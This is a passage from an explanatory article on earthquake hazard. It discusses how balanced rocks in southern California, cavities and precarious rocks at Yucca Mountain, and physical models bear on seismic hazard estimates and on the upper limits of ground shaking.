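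Return period also affects whether the rocks conflict with hazard estimates. Estimates of rarer shaking depend more on how much the models assume shaking varies, and the mean estimate depends more on a few pessimistic branches. Biasi, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Ground Motion Prediction Constraints and Hazard Curve Evaluation in Southern California*, found the same pattern across many rocks. Most were not inconsistent with USGS estimates for a return period of 475 years, but many were inconsistent with those for 2,475 years.

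An error in the scatter could produce this trend, as an example shows. Suppose the fault in Anderson and Brune's example, where the median PGA at the site is 0.36 g, produces a magnitude 8 earthquake every 200 years. The middle column of the table uses the full scatter of their ground-motion model, a standard deviation of 0.43 in natural logarithms. The next column uses 0.20, which Biasi and colleagues give as a rough upper limit on the variation from one San Andreas earthquake to the next.

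| Return period | PGA with a scatter of 0.43 | PGA with a scatter of 0.20 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 years | 0.39 g | 0.37 g | 4% |
| 2,475 years | 0.66 g | 0.48 g | 28% |
| 10,000 years | 0.87 g | 0.54 g | 38% |

The median earthquake is the same in both columns. The scatter hardly affects the 475-year estimate, because shaking at the site exceeds that level in more than two out of five earthquakes. Shaking exceeds the 10,000-year level in only one earthquake in 50, so that estimate depends mostly on the scatter.

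### Does the shaking vary between earthquakes or between places?

The smaller scatter in the table would apply if the ergodic assumption is wrong and much of the scatter among recording stations repeats at each site. Doubts about the assumption arose partly from the Mojave rocks. Anderson and Brune noticed that the rocks were reasonably consistent with a 1986 hazard map by the seismologist Steven Wesnousky. For Mojave sites, his map differed from later ones mainly in using only the average shaking for each magnitude and distance. The later maps added the scatter among stations, so the strongest shaking they predicted kept rising as the time period grew longer.

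Biasi and colleagues supported this explanation with more rocks. When they plotted toppling accelerations against distance from the San Andreas, the rocks were consistent with the median shaking on hard rock in earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 to 8.0. This made it unlikely that earthquakes had shaken the same sites much harder. Biasi told High Country News that the width of the tail in these distributions of shaking "is the most expensive thing in earthquake engineering", because it determines how much rare, extreme shaking a structure must withstand.

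A smaller scatter alone does not explain how the rocks survived. Suppose a rock beside the fault in the table topples whenever the PGA exceeds 0.4 g. To have even a 5% chance of surviving 50 earthquakes, it must have no more than a 6% chance of falling in each. This requires a median PGA at the site of at most 0.29 g with a scatter of 0.20, or 0.20 g with the full scatter of 0.43. The model's median is 0.36 g.

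The rock's survival is consistent with two explanations. The ground-motion model may have the right scatter but greatly overestimate the median. Or most of the scatter may repeat from one earthquake to the next at a given site, and the rock may stand at a site that always shakes somewhat less than average. The second explanation requires a less drastic correction. If the random part of the scatter is 0.20 and the rest repeats, nearly three in ten sites would have a median of 0.29 g or less.

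These possibilities have different consequences for other places. If the model overestimates the median, the estimated hazard is too high across the region. If the scatter repeats from one earthquake to the next, some sites consistently shake weakly and others strongly, and any balanced rocks at the strongly shaken sites have probably fallen. A survey of standing rocks would then find mostly weakly shaken sites, and an engineer could not safely assume equally low shaking at a site without rocks.

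A smaller scatter probably can't fully explain the 65% reduction at Lovejoy Buttes. In the example, removing the scatter entirely would lower the 10,000-year shaking from 0.87 g to 0.36 g, or by 59%. Halving the rate of earthquakes would lower it by only 12%, so an error in how often the fault ruptures would explain little of the reduction. The actual hazard model for the site is much more complicated, but a reduction that large suggests that the median shaking there is lower than the value used in the model, either because the ground-motion models are wrong in general or because this site shakes less than similar sites.

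### Could the ruptures or the rocks be the problem?

Fault interaction is a better explanation for the rocks in the San Bernardino Mountains than for those farther north-west. The 1857 Fort Tejon earthquake ruptured some 400 km of the San Andreas and passed directly by the rocks near Palmdale, so a jump to another fault cannot explain why they stood through it. Including ruptures that jump between faults also does not by itself reconcile a hazard model with the rocks. UCERF3 includes them, and Rood et al. still found conflicts when they used it. Biasi and colleagues found that UCERF3's magnitudes for the northern San Jacinto fault were inconsistent with the rocks nearby. A standard ground-motion model may treat a rupture that jumps as one long earthquake, and so miss the weaker shaking that Grant Ludwig and colleagues propose near the jump.

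Errors in the rocks' ages would have to be very large to remove the conflict near the San Andreas. If each great earthquake had an even chance of toppling the Palmdale rock, the rock would have at least a 5% chance of surviving only if it had been through no more than about four of them, which means it became precarious within the last 900 years or so. One rock could have become precarious that recently, but this is harder to believe of dozens of rocks at several sites, given how many have old surfaces.

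Errors in fragility estimates, such as those from overlooking broad hidden contacts, are more troubling because many rocks could share them. Anderson and Brune listed poor calibration of toppling against PGA as a possible explanation, and later studies reduced that problem by including PGV/PGA. But in August 2026, Chen and colleagues still described extracting rock and contact geometry, and modelling fragility, as the two main obstacles to using balanced rocks in hazard assessment.

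Chance is the least likely explanation for the disagreement. Brune, Biasi and colleagues argued in 2010 that the conflicting sites were too numerous and too widely spread for it to be a statistical accident.

More recordings at the rocks could distinguish between some of these explanations. A seismometer beside a balanced rock would show within a few years whether the site consistently shakes less than its neighbours in small and moderate earthquakes, as Stirling and colleagues found at low frequencies. To measure how the ground moves when hundreds of kilometres of the San Andreas rupture at once, seismologists will have to wait for the next great earthquake.

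## What did the fragile features at Yucca Mountain show?

Yucca Mountain, the designated site of the US nuclear waste repository, is a ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas. The plan was to store up to 70,000 tonnes of high-level radioactive waste, including spent fuel from power plants and the military, in 40 miles of tunnels about 300 m below the crest and 300 m above the water table. The main long-term danger is water seeping into the tunnels, corroding the canisters and carrying radioactive material downwards. Strong shaking could make this worse by damaging the canisters or bringing rock down on them.

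The repository had a nominal lifetime of 10,000 years, and analysts had to consider shaking with as little as a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in that time, or a rate of 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) per year. Hanks and colleagues explain why such a rate can be meaningful even though the mountain is less than 13 million years old. Large earthquakes on the nearest faults happen about once every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so shaking with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per year would occur at the site in roughly one of every 1,000 to 2,000 of these earthquakes.

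### How the estimate reached 11 g

The 1998 PSHA for the site took three years. Six teams of three experts described the faults and their earthquakes, and seven other experts estimated the shaking. They concentrated on a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, for which the study gave a PGA of about 0.7 g. Analysts later extended the same hazard curves to much lower rates:

| Yearly rate | Return period | PGA | PGV |
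|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 11 g | 13 m/s |

For comparison, the highest PGV in a collection of more than 100,000 earthquake records was 3.2 m/s.

Two causes of the high values were the lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, and disagreement and doubt about the ground-motion models. According to Hanks and colleagues' report on a 2004 workshop, one of the seven experts, John Anderson, greatly widened his range of uncertainty for shaking close to a fault near the end of the study. He thought all the models might be wrong, and he was concerned that they predicted stronger shaking than the balanced rocks seemed to allow. The rocks were a reason to extend the range only toward weaker shaking, but Anderson, like the other experts, used a symmetric range, which gave equal weight to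 much stronger shaking. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, his estimates supplied about half of the mean hazard for PGA and 30% for PGV, so his concern about the rocks helped to raise the hazard estimate. None of the experts knew what their models implied at such low rates, because the study was not meant to cover them.

Some people on the project argued that the extreme values did not matter as long as the repository still met its safety standard. Leon Reiter of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body that oversaw the science, rejected this at the workshop. He said unrealistic shaking could distort understanding of how the repository would behave, add unreasonable costs and undermine scientific confidence in the project. The Board had already advised the Department of Energy in 2003 to find a bound based on sound physical principles.

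The Department set up the Extreme Ground Motion Committee in September 2003. Thomas Hanks of the US Geological Survey chaired it, and James Brune was a member. After the workshop, the Department funded a five-year research programme at $1 million a year. The programme covered the physical limits to shaking, fragile features, and how often extreme shaking and the conditions that cause it occur.

### Cavities in the tunnel walls

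About 85% of the waste tunnels were to run through a layer of tuff in which gas cavities, or lithophysae, make up a fifth of the volume. The cavities range from 1 cm to nearly 2 m across and are usually 10 to 50 cm apart. They weaken the rock, so strong shaking should have left visible damage.

Geologists had already mapped the cavities in detail on 3 m by 1 m panels of tunnel wall. They inspected 1,444 cavities and found long cooling fractures cutting through seven and shear fractures through five. None of the 1,444 had appreciable damage to its walls.

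The Department's contractor, Bechtel SAIC Company (2005), in *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, estimated how much shaking it would have taken to damage them. The work combined three kinds of evidence:

- **Laboratory tests.** Engineers compressed 19 large cores of the rock, each 288 mm in diameter, until they failed. They calculated the shear strain at failure, which measures how far the rock is distorted sideways. Visible damage would begin at a strain of about 0.10%, and damage would be massive at 0.25%. The most likely threshold was 0.16%.
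- **Simulated fractures.** A computer model treated the rock as thousands of bonded particles. As the strain approached the failure level, long fractures formed and linked the cavities. The real tunnel walls have only short, unconnected cracks, which geologists attribute to cooling.
- **Simulated shaking.** A model of seismic waves passing through the mountain gave the PGV needed to produce the damaging strains. If the rock softens considerably under strong shaking, the PGV is 1.0 to 2.3 m/s, with a most likely value of 1.7 m/s. If it softens less, the PGV is 1.7 to 4.8 m/s, with a most likely value of 3.2 m/s.

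The earlier survival calculation used two fragility curves based on these two ranges, and it found the 1998 rates too high with either curve. Hanks and colleagues thought even these curves might be too generous. They considered it unlikely that the PGV at the cavities had reached 1 to 2 m/s since the rock formed, because the cavities lack even minor damage.

The contractor acknowledged several limitations. The tunnels expose only a small part of the rock, and the geologists who studied the fractures were not looking specifically for earthquake damage. The fracture model was two-dimensional, and the seismic wave model was one-dimensional. The cores were also small compared with the largest cavities. Engineers generally wanted a core at least five times as wide as the cavities in it, so they could test only cavities up to about 6 cm across and relied on the computer model for larger ones.

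The cavities are 12.8 million years old, which is too young to test a rate of 10⁻⁸ a year directly. If shaking of 13 m/s occurs once in 100 million years on average, there is an 88% chance that none has occurred since they formed. At the usual 5% threshold, their survival can rule out return periods only up to about 4 million years. The workshop committee recognised this limit. It was convinced that a PGV of 3.5 m/s had never passed through the cavities, but wrote that whether it could "will be decided on other grounds".

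### Rocks on the west face

The roughly 100 precarious rocks that Brune and his colleagues found stand on the mountain's steep west face, within a kilometre of the Solitario Canyon Fault. In 2009, Purvance and colleagues calculated the fragility of nine of them, five single rocks and four stacks. Three of the single rocks, including one called Matt Cubed, would have an even chance of falling in a brief jolt of about 0.5 g. In shaking with longer pulses, they would have the same chance of falling at lower accelerations.

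The team also tested the nine rocks with simulated ground motions based on the 1998 hazard curve. Of 16 motions that represented a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year, 13 toppled most or all of the rocks. Shaking that rare would occur only 0.7 times on average in 70,000 years, so a rock that has been precarious for that long would have an even chance of never experiencing it. The stronger evidence against the curve comes from weaker shaking, which the curve predicted much more often.

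To date the rocks, geologists measured chlorine-36 in feldspar, because the tuff has little or no quartz. They looked for surfaces that showed when each rock had become free-standing. The top of Matt Cubed had an exposure age of 84,000 years, but the bedrock it stands on had an age of only 58,000, so they estimated a fragility age of 50,000 to 70,000 years. The top of Nichole, a rock on the crest, had been exposed for 178,000 years. These ages are plausible because the mountain erodes slowly. Its cliffs retreat about a metre every 100,000 years, as blocks 1 to 2 m across fall away. The rock layers also tilt about 5° back into the mountain, which makes the rocks less likely to fall down the slope.

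The table gives the factor by which the 1998 mean rates would have to fall for each rock to have a 5% chance of surviving. The third column is from Hanks and colleagues. The last two follow from it, because the factor is proportional to the fragility age if a rock's fragility has stayed the same.

| Rock or stack | Fragility age (years) | Factor at that age | Factor if 15,000 years old | Age at which the conflict disappears |
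|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichole | 180,000–200,000 or more | 35–39 | 2.9 | 5,100 years |
| Matt Cubed | 50,000–70,000 | 21–30 | 6.4 | 2,400 years |
| Tripod | 60,000–75,000 | 22–27 | 5.5 | 2,800 years |
| Whitney | 60,000–75,000 or more | 12–15 | 3.0 | 5,000 years |
| Len | 63,000–77,000 | 5.4–6.6 | 1.3 | 11,700 years |

The 15,000-year figure is the minimum age from desert varnish, which was 12,000 to 17,000 years old on these rocks. Hanks and colleagues accepted that the rocks would no longer be strong evidence against the mean hazard curve if they were really this young. The conflict would be much smaller but would not quite disappear, because by the arithmetic in the table, Len would have about a 2% chance of surviving and the other four would have much less.

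The conflict would disappear entirely only if the rocks had become precarious within the past 2,400 to 11,700 years. The varnish is evidence against this, because a rock well covered with it has probably hardly changed shape while the varnish was growing. However, the hidden contact beneath the rock may have changed.

### The earthquake of 77,000 years ago

About 77,000 years ago, three faults near the site moved together in an earthquake during a volcanic eruption, and black ash settled in the open cracks. The faults slipped a combined 2.7 m, and the estimated magnitude was 6.7. The earthquake was the largest in a record thought to be complete for the past 100,000 years, and possibly the largest in 760,000 years.

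Purvance and colleagues tested their nine features with four simulations of this earthquake. The simulations differed in how far the fault slipped and whether the rupture travelled slower or faster than shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side.

| Fault slip | Slower rupture | Faster rupture |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2 of 9 fell | None fell |
| 2.7 m | 5 of 9 fell | 3 of 9 fell |

If all nine had already been standing in their present form, the shaking in three of the four simulations would have been too strong. But Hanks and colleagues concluded that only two of the rocks they had dated, Nichole and Doozy, were probably old enough. Doozy is the least stable rock known on the west face, but the team did not calculate its fragility because it had rotated in the past. This leaves Nichole, which fell in only one simulation, the slower rupture with 2.7 m of slip. The simulations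 were also two-dimensional, which typically makes the shaking about 1.5 times as strong as in three-dimensional ones. The test therefore shows little about how strong the shaking was. Hanks and colleagues also inferred weak shaking from the landscape, where they found no visible effect of the earthquake.

### Cliffs shattered by nuclear tests

Underground nuclear tests at the Nevada Test Site, next to Yucca Mountain, showed what extreme shaking does to cliffs. Close to the explosions, ground acceleration reached 5 to 10 g and velocity reached 5 to 10 m/s, about as high as the 1998 PSHA predicted for rates of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. The Boxcar test of 1968 and others nearby broke boulders about 5 m across from a bluff 1.5 km from the Boxcar crater. The Rickey test knocked 2 to 4 m off the face of a ridge, as much as natural erosion at Yucca Mountain removes in 200,000 to 400,000 years.

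Susan Buckingham and John Whitney measured about 3,300 m³ of boulders and smaller fragments below a 707 m stretch of Yucca Mountain's crest. At the average rate of cliff retreat, about 7,100 m³ should have fallen in the past 100,000 years alone, and boulders on these slopes can last for hundreds of thousands of years. The cliff there is about 10 m high, so a collapse like the one at Rickey would have brought down 14,000 to 28,000 m³.

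Some of the missing rock may have broken up and washed away, or may lie buried in the thin sediment at the foot of the slope. Explosions also produce sharper and simpler waves than earthquakes do. Still, there is no sign of the extra rock that a widespread collapse should have left. Hanks and colleagues concluded that shaking comparable to that from the nuclear tests had not occurred at Yucca Mountain for at least 250,000 years, and perhaps 500,000.

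This conclusion is consistent with the 1998 hazard curve. When adjusted to the surface, the curve puts the rate of shaking with a PGV above 5 m/s at less than one in a million per year. If that is correct, there is a better than even chance of no such shaking in 500,000 years. The lack of boulders would be evidence against the curve only if much weaker and more frequent shaking could also bring down the cliffs.

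### Why the estimate was too high

Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 mean hazard curve significantly overstated the hazard, and not only at the extreme rates that had prompted the research. The cavities test shaking of 1 m/s or more, with rates below about 10⁻⁵ per year. The balanced rocks test a PGV of about 10 to 30 cm/s at rates between 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, a range that includes the 10⁻⁴ rate for which the experts had designed their study. Extending the curve too far therefore cannot fully explain the overestimate.

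Baker and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that the ground-motion models of the 1990s predicted too high a PGV. Models from 2008 drew on many more recordings of large earthquakes at close range, and gave a lower median PGV and less scatter.

Hanks and colleagues checked this explanation with two simplified hazard models. For the first, they took 125 recordings from within 15 km of earthquakes of magnitude 6.3 to 7.3 and adjusted them to the depth of the repository. The median PGV was 12.5 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.70 in natural logarithms. They assumed one such earthquake every 30,000 years on the two main faults. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per year, this model gives a PGV of about 0.5 m/s, compared with 2.5 m/s at the same depth on the 1998 mean curve.

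That comparison exaggerates the effect of the new data, because the simplified model leaves out smaller earthquakes and uncertainty about which model is right. The 1998 median curve is a fairer comparison, and both simplified models gave lower hazard than that too. Their results were consistent with most of the balanced rocks, which were not used to build the models. However, most of the 125 recordings came from soil rather than rock, and few recordings of strong shaking anywhere come from faults like those at Yucca Mountain, where the crust is being pulled apart.

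At the lowest rates, the spread among the experts' models caused much of the problem. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the median curve was still below 3.6 m/s at repository depth, while the mean curve reached about 11 m/s. A minority of branches with high medians or large scatter therefore produced most of the mean hazard.

It is less clear whether the lognormal distribution itself was at fault. *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Stamatakos, 2017) describes a study of aftershocks of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, in which very high PGAs were rarer than a lognormal distribution predicted. A distribution with a thinner upper tail gave considerably lower estimates at low rates. But Hanks and colleagues looked at PGV in a much broader set of earthquakes and found that the lognormal distribution fitted the data up to at least three standard deviations above the median. They saw no justification for cutting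 it off at any fixed number of standard deviations.

### What the agencies did with the evidence

The Department of Energy used the cavities but apparently not the balanced rocks. The contractor's 2005 analysis turned the damage thresholds into an upper bound on PGV, expressed as a range of probabilities, for simulations of the repository's long-term safety. The Department applied for a licence in 2008 and later gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised hazard curves for very low rates. According to Stamatakos, these combined the strain threshold from the cavities with a panel's judgement of the largest stress an earthquake on the local faults could release. The panel's judgement lowered the estimated hazard more than the strain threshold did. Neither method used the balanced rocks, so the revision did not address their conflict with the curve at rates near 10⁻⁴.

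The Department inferred more from the cavities than their survival can show. It treated a level of shaking that had not occurred in 12.8 million years as an upper limit on shaking with a return period of 100 million years. The first limitation in Bechtel SAIC's analysis was that stronger shaking might have occurred before the rock formed, or might occur in the future.

Stamatakos wrote his review for the Commission at its research contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, though the review does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. He concluded that the original curve was conservative, meaning that it leaned toward overestimating the hazard, at rates below about 10⁻⁶. An overestimate would make the repository look more dangerous than it was, so correcting it could only help the Department's case.

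Politics and funding decided the project's future instead. The Department tried to withdraw its application in 2010, and the Commission suspended its review the next year. When Hanks and colleagues published their findings in 2013, no one had planned a new PSHA for the site. After a court ordered the Commission to resume its review, the Commission's staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the design met the safety requirements for the period after closure, but recommended against authorising construction because the Department had not secured the land and water rights. As of 2026, the Commission has not authorised construction, and the mountain holds no waste.

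## Is there a strongest possible ground motion?

Any physical limit on shaking has to come from the mechanics of rock, since the fragile features at Yucca Mountain cannot set one. The standard theory of seismic waves has no limit because it treats rock as perfectly elastic, so doubling the slip on a fault always doubles the shaking. Hanks and colleagues point out in their workshop report that limits exist only because real rock has finite strength.

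A limit could arise at the fault, along the path of the waves, or near the site. A fault can release only the stress that has built up on it. Waves lose energy if they crush or crack the rock they pass through, and weak ground near the site may fail before it can transmit the strongest motion. For a shear wave, stress and ground velocity are linked by

ground velocity = shear stress / (density × wave speed)

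*Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion* uses this relation to set a limit near the site, where a wave cannot carry more stress than the rock's shear strength. Suppose a rock has a density of 2,200 kg/m³, a shear-wave speed of 1,900 m/s, and a strength of 1 MPa plus the pressure of the rock above it, which is roughly the paper's yield rule. At a depth of 300 m, its strength is about 7.5 MPa, so the wave cannot move the rock faster than 1.8 m/s. At 3 km, the limit is almost 16 m/s. This is why rock near the site usually sets the tightest limit, although waves that reverberate in a shallow layer can add up to more than the limit for a single wave.

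Shallow rock is also easy to sample and test, though the results apply only to the site sampled. A limit on what faults can release would apply much more widely, but nobody can inspect a fault at a depth of 10 km.

Soft soil can limit shaking even more than rock does. *The challenge of defining upper bounds on earthquake ground motions* (Bommer, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2004) compares a soil layer to a fuse, because once the layer fails, it cannot pass on any stronger motion to the layers above. Estimates from the 1970s put the highest possible PGA at about 0.15 g on soft clay and 0.6 g on medium-dense sand. But soil failure mainly limits horizontal shaking. When the ground liquefied at Port Island in Kobe in 1995, the horizontal PGA was only about a quarter of what elastic theory predicted, while the vertical PGA was close to the prediction.

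### The most violent earthquake the fault could produce

Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) made the most detailed attempt to calculate a limit, in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*. They imagined the Solitario Canyon Fault, beside the repository site, releasing nearly all its stress at once.

The model is based on stress measurements in boreholes, which suggest that the fault is close to slipping. The shear stress along the fault is about 0.6 times the stress clamping it shut, and the model assumes that this ratio holds down to 10 km. Slip begins at that depth and spreads upwards. At each point on the fault, the advancing rupture raises the ratio to 0.7, the level at which the fault gives way. The friction coefficient then falls to 0.1, so the fault releases about five-sixths of its original shear stress.

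Andrews wrote in 2004 that he had chosen 0.1 "arbitrarily", because little was known about how far friction can fall. A plausible mechanism for such a large drop is that sliding heats the water trapped in the fault, and the rising water pressure pushes the two sides apart. He thought this might have happened on part of the fault in Taiwan's 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake.

The model fault slips 15 m. That is more than twice the largest slip known from any historical or geologically recent earthquake of this type, in which the crust is being pulled apart. The rupture also travels faster than shear waves, so that waves from different parts of the fault reach the repository almost together. Hanks and colleagues give the resulting peak velocities at repository depth:

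| Behaviour of the rock | Horizontal PGV | Vertical PGV |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, so it never fails | 4.33 m/s | 5.78 m/s |
| Yields in shear | 3.59 m/s | 4.29 m/s |
| Yields in shear, and porous rock below the repository compacts | Hardly changed | About 3.1 m/s |

Yielding reduces the horizontal velocity by only 17%. Andrews explained that when the rupture is this fast, the first strong motion at the site is a compressional wave, and the rock does not yield until a reflection arrives from the surface. If only small patches of the fault released so much stress, the rupture would be slower and more of the motion would be shear waves, which the rock's strength would limit more.

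The last row depends on the Calico Hills Formation, a layer of porous volcanic rock about 300 m below the repository. In laboratory tests, the pores in its weakest samples collapsed under load, and the rock absorbed up to 90% of the energy. This limit arises along the path. The weakest samples had about the crushing strength that Andrews assumed, but by 2013 nobody had repeated the calculation with the full laboratory results.

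### How firm is the calculated limit?

The calculation is complicated enough that a programming error could have gone unnoticed. Harris, Barall and colleagues (2011), in *Verifying a computational method for predicting extreme ground motion*, compared several independent computer codes on simplified versions of the problem, and the codes gave similar results. This is good evidence that Andrews's code solved its equations correctly. The comparison did not test the assumptions about stress and friction, because all the codes used the same ones.

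Like the simulations of the earthquake 77,000 years ago, the original model is two-dimensional and probably overestimates the shaking, because it treats the fault as infinitely long and uniform along its length. In the code comparison, the PGV in three dimensions was about 0.6 times the two-dimensional value. If the same ratio applied to the full model with yielding rock, the limits would be about 2.2 m/s horizontally and 2.6 m/s vertically.

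Other assumptions could raise the limit. Andrews and colleagues noted that the slip and the ground velocities could be a third larger if the fault were stressed as highly as possible and friction fell to zero. In elastic rock, PGV would then be about 5.8 m/s horizontally and 7.7 m/s vertically.

The shape of the fault matters too. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, changed the fault's dip at depth from 60° to 50° and doubled the cohesion of the shallow rock, the part of its strength that does not depend on pressure. Together, the changes raised both the horizontal and the vertical PGV by more than 1 m/s, to over 5 m/s. Both changes are plausible, since no one has seen the fault at depth and Andrews's value for cohesion was already a compromise between strong intact rock and weak joints. The depth to which the fault ruptures and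 the structure of the fault zone made little difference.

The vertical limit is less useful than the horizontal one. Andrews and colleagues (2007) put it at 5.7 m/s, close to the value for elastic rock in the table. The vertical PGV in the 1998 hazard estimate is lower than this even at a rate of one in 100 million per year, so the limit does not rule out any part of that estimate. The limit also depends on the rupture outrunning shear waves for a long distance, and in 2004 seismologists still disagreed about how much of a fault could rupture that fast. More recent simulations, described in the Seismological Society of America's *Simulations Show Distinct Ground Motion Signatures of Supershear Earthquakes*, support the idea that long ruptures of this kind shake the ground harder than slower ones.

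The horizontal limit does conflict with the 1998 estimate. The mean hazard curve exceeds the limit for yielding rock at an annual rate of about 3 in 10 million, and it reaches about 11 m/s at an annual rate of 1 in 100 million. The highest horizontal value above, 5.8 m/s, is about half that. The calculations give good reason to reject the far end of the curve, but they leave the limit uncertain by a factor of two or more.

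### Why not cut off the bell curve?

A much easier way to remove extreme values is to cut off the distribution of shaking at some number of standard deviations above the median, often two or three. Bommer and colleagues cite a proposal from 2000 for a cutoff at two standard deviations, on the grounds that stronger motions are "unlikely". They agree that such motions are unlikely, but they are still possible. About one earthquake in 44 produces shaking above that cutoff. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 50,000 years, the cutoff therefore rules out shaking expected there about once every 2.2 million years.

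The cutoff also does not behave like a limit set by the ground at the site, because it rises with the median shaking predicted for each earthquake. In Baker's example, each standard deviation multiplies the shaking by about 1.8, so a cutoff at three standard deviations is nearly six times the median. The cutoff would be about 0.6 g for an earthquake with a median PGA of 0.1 g at the site, and about 2.9 g for one with a median of 0.5 g. If the ground can transmit 2.9 g from the second earthquake, its strength cannot limit shaking from the first to 0.6 g. The cutoff would also differ between the ground-motion models in a logic tree.

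Recorded peak ground velocities do not justify a cutoff either, since they fit the lognormal distribution up to at least three standard deviations. According to Bommer and colleagues, checking the tail beyond that would take several thousand records for every combination of magnitude, distance and ground type. When two researchers fitted a distribution with a built-in maximum, the maximum was usually about six standard deviations, too far beyond the data to confirm.

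The effect of a cutoff depends on the site and on how rare the estimated motion is. For a hypothetical site 25 km from a zone of earthquakes, Bommer and colleagues found that cutoffs at three and six standard deviations gave almost the same result at an annual rate of one in 10,000, but that the choice largely determined the result at one in 10 million. At Yucca Mountain, a cutoff at three standard deviations would not have changed the estimate significantly even at one in 100 million, according to an analysis that Gabriel Toro presented at the 2004 workshop. Much of the estimated hazard there came from disagreement among the experts' models, which a cutoff within each model does not remove.

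### Maximum values that earthquakes exceeded

Engineers have proposed upper limits on ground motion since the early decades of strong-motion recording. Beresnev (2019), in *The Strongest Possible Earthquake Ground Motion*, writes that before the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, it was commonly thought that PGA could not exceed 0.5 g. A single record, from El Centro, California, in 1940, strongly influenced that belief. The table compares later measurements with some of the limits that Bommer and colleagues collected.

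| Proposed maximum | Proposed by | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| PGA of 0.5 g | Housner, 1965 | 1.8 g horizontal, Northridge, California, 1994 |
| PGV of 0.91 m/s | Newmark and Hall, 1969 | 3.18 m/s, Chi-Chi, Taiwan, 1999 |
| PGV of 1.5 m/s | Ambraseys, 1969 | 3.18 m/s, Chi-Chi, 1999 |
| PGV of 3 m/s | Esteva, 1970 | 3.18 m/s, Chi-Chi, 1999 |
| PGA of 1.8 g | Hanks and Johnson, 1976 | 2.5 g horizontal, Iwate–Miyagi, Japan, 2008 |
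| PGA of 2.0 g where the crust is being compressed | McGarr, 1982 | 2.5 g horizontal, Iwate–Miyagi, 2008 |

The comparison is not always fair, because some of the proposed limits were for rock, and the ground near an instrument can amplify the shaking. But the proposed limits rose as the records did. Bommer and colleagues observed that people judge whether a limit is reasonable partly by how far it lies above the current record. In 2004 they predicted that a record of, say, 3 g would change opinions about what was physically possible.

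Four years later, the magnitude 6.9 Iwate–Miyagi earthquake exceeded that figure. NIED (2008), the Japanese institute that runs the instruments, reported a peak acceleration of 3.9 g vertically and 4.1 g with all three directions combined, at a station almost directly above the middle of the fault. Another station recorded the horizontal 2.5 g in the table, according to *Occurrence Mechanism of Large Acceleration in KiK-net Seismic Records* (2017). Japan built its dense network of instruments after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, when no instrument recorded the shaking in the most heavily damaged part of the city.

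Ground failure contributed to the 3.9 g reading. An instrument 260 m below the same station recorded a vertical acceleration of only 0.7 g. Aoi, Kunugi and Fujiwara compared the surface layer to a trampoline in *Trampoline Effect in Extreme Ground Motion*. In Beresnev's account, the shaking threw part of the loose ground upwards, and it fell freely for a moment before landing and producing sharp spikes of acceleration. The failure of the weak ground therefore increased the vertical peak, although weak ground had seemed likely to limit the shaking. Beresnev estimates that this effect could produce up to 7 g on soft ground.

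Moderate earthquakes can also produce accelerations this high. The magnitude 6.3 Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 produced 2.21 g vertically and 1.41 g horizontally at a school in Heathcote Valley, where Jeong and Bradley (2015) found that the valley's shape and soft sediments amplify shaking. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in Japan a few weeks later produced more than 2 g at several stations. A larger earthquake shakes a wider area for longer, but its peak acceleration close to the fault may be no higher.

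In October 2025, Guinness World Records still listed the 2008 measurement as the largest peak ground acceleration measured in an earthquake. The listing excludes rock bursts, the small tremors caused by mining. One rock burst with a magnitude below 1 produced 7.7 g in a mine. It shook the rock about 100 times a second or faster, so the ground velocity was probably only about 0.1 m/s.

### What makes a limit more than a record?

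The strongest shaking recorded so far shows only that the true limit is at least that high. Anderson compiled 445 of the strongest records available by 2013 in *Extension of Database on Exceptional Strong Motion Accelerograms*. Of these, 71 exceeded an acceleration of 1 g and 41 exceeded a velocity of 1 m/s. He called the highest values at each frequency of shaking the "current empirical upper bound". An earlier version of his collection represented about 150,000 instrument-years, the equivalent of 1,500 instruments running for a century. More instruments and more time will tend to raise the highest recorded values even if earthquakes do not change.

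The record for ground velocity depended on the location of one instrument. Vassiliou (2020), in *How Fast Can the Ground Really Move?*, explains that the station that measured the record 3.18 m/s in the Chi-Chi earthquake was extremely close to the fault, on the side that was thrust upwards. Directly across the fault, the highest velocity was 1.15 m/s.

Even an apparent ceiling in the data can be misleading. The highest peak ground velocities in Anderson's earlier collection, plotted by Hanks and colleagues, seemed to level off at about 1 m/s regardless of magnitude, except for the largest Chi-Chi value. But for earthquakes below magnitude 7.5, 1 m/s is only one to two standard deviations above the median close to the fault. Higher values may be missing because few instruments have been close to the fault during a large earthquake.

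A calculated limit has the same weakness if one of its inputs is itself a record high. Beresnev calculated the shaking from faults whose sides slip past each other at up to 2 m/s, the highest speed he considered well supported by observations. For a magnitude 6 earthquake, the peak acceleration and velocity were about 1 g and 0.9 m/s. Scaling the result to magnitude 9 gave about 2 g and 1.7 m/s, and he put the limit on hard rock at roughly 3 g and 2 m/s. In his formula, however, acceleration increases with the square of the slip speed, so the 3 g limit becomes 12 g if faults can slip at 4 m/s.

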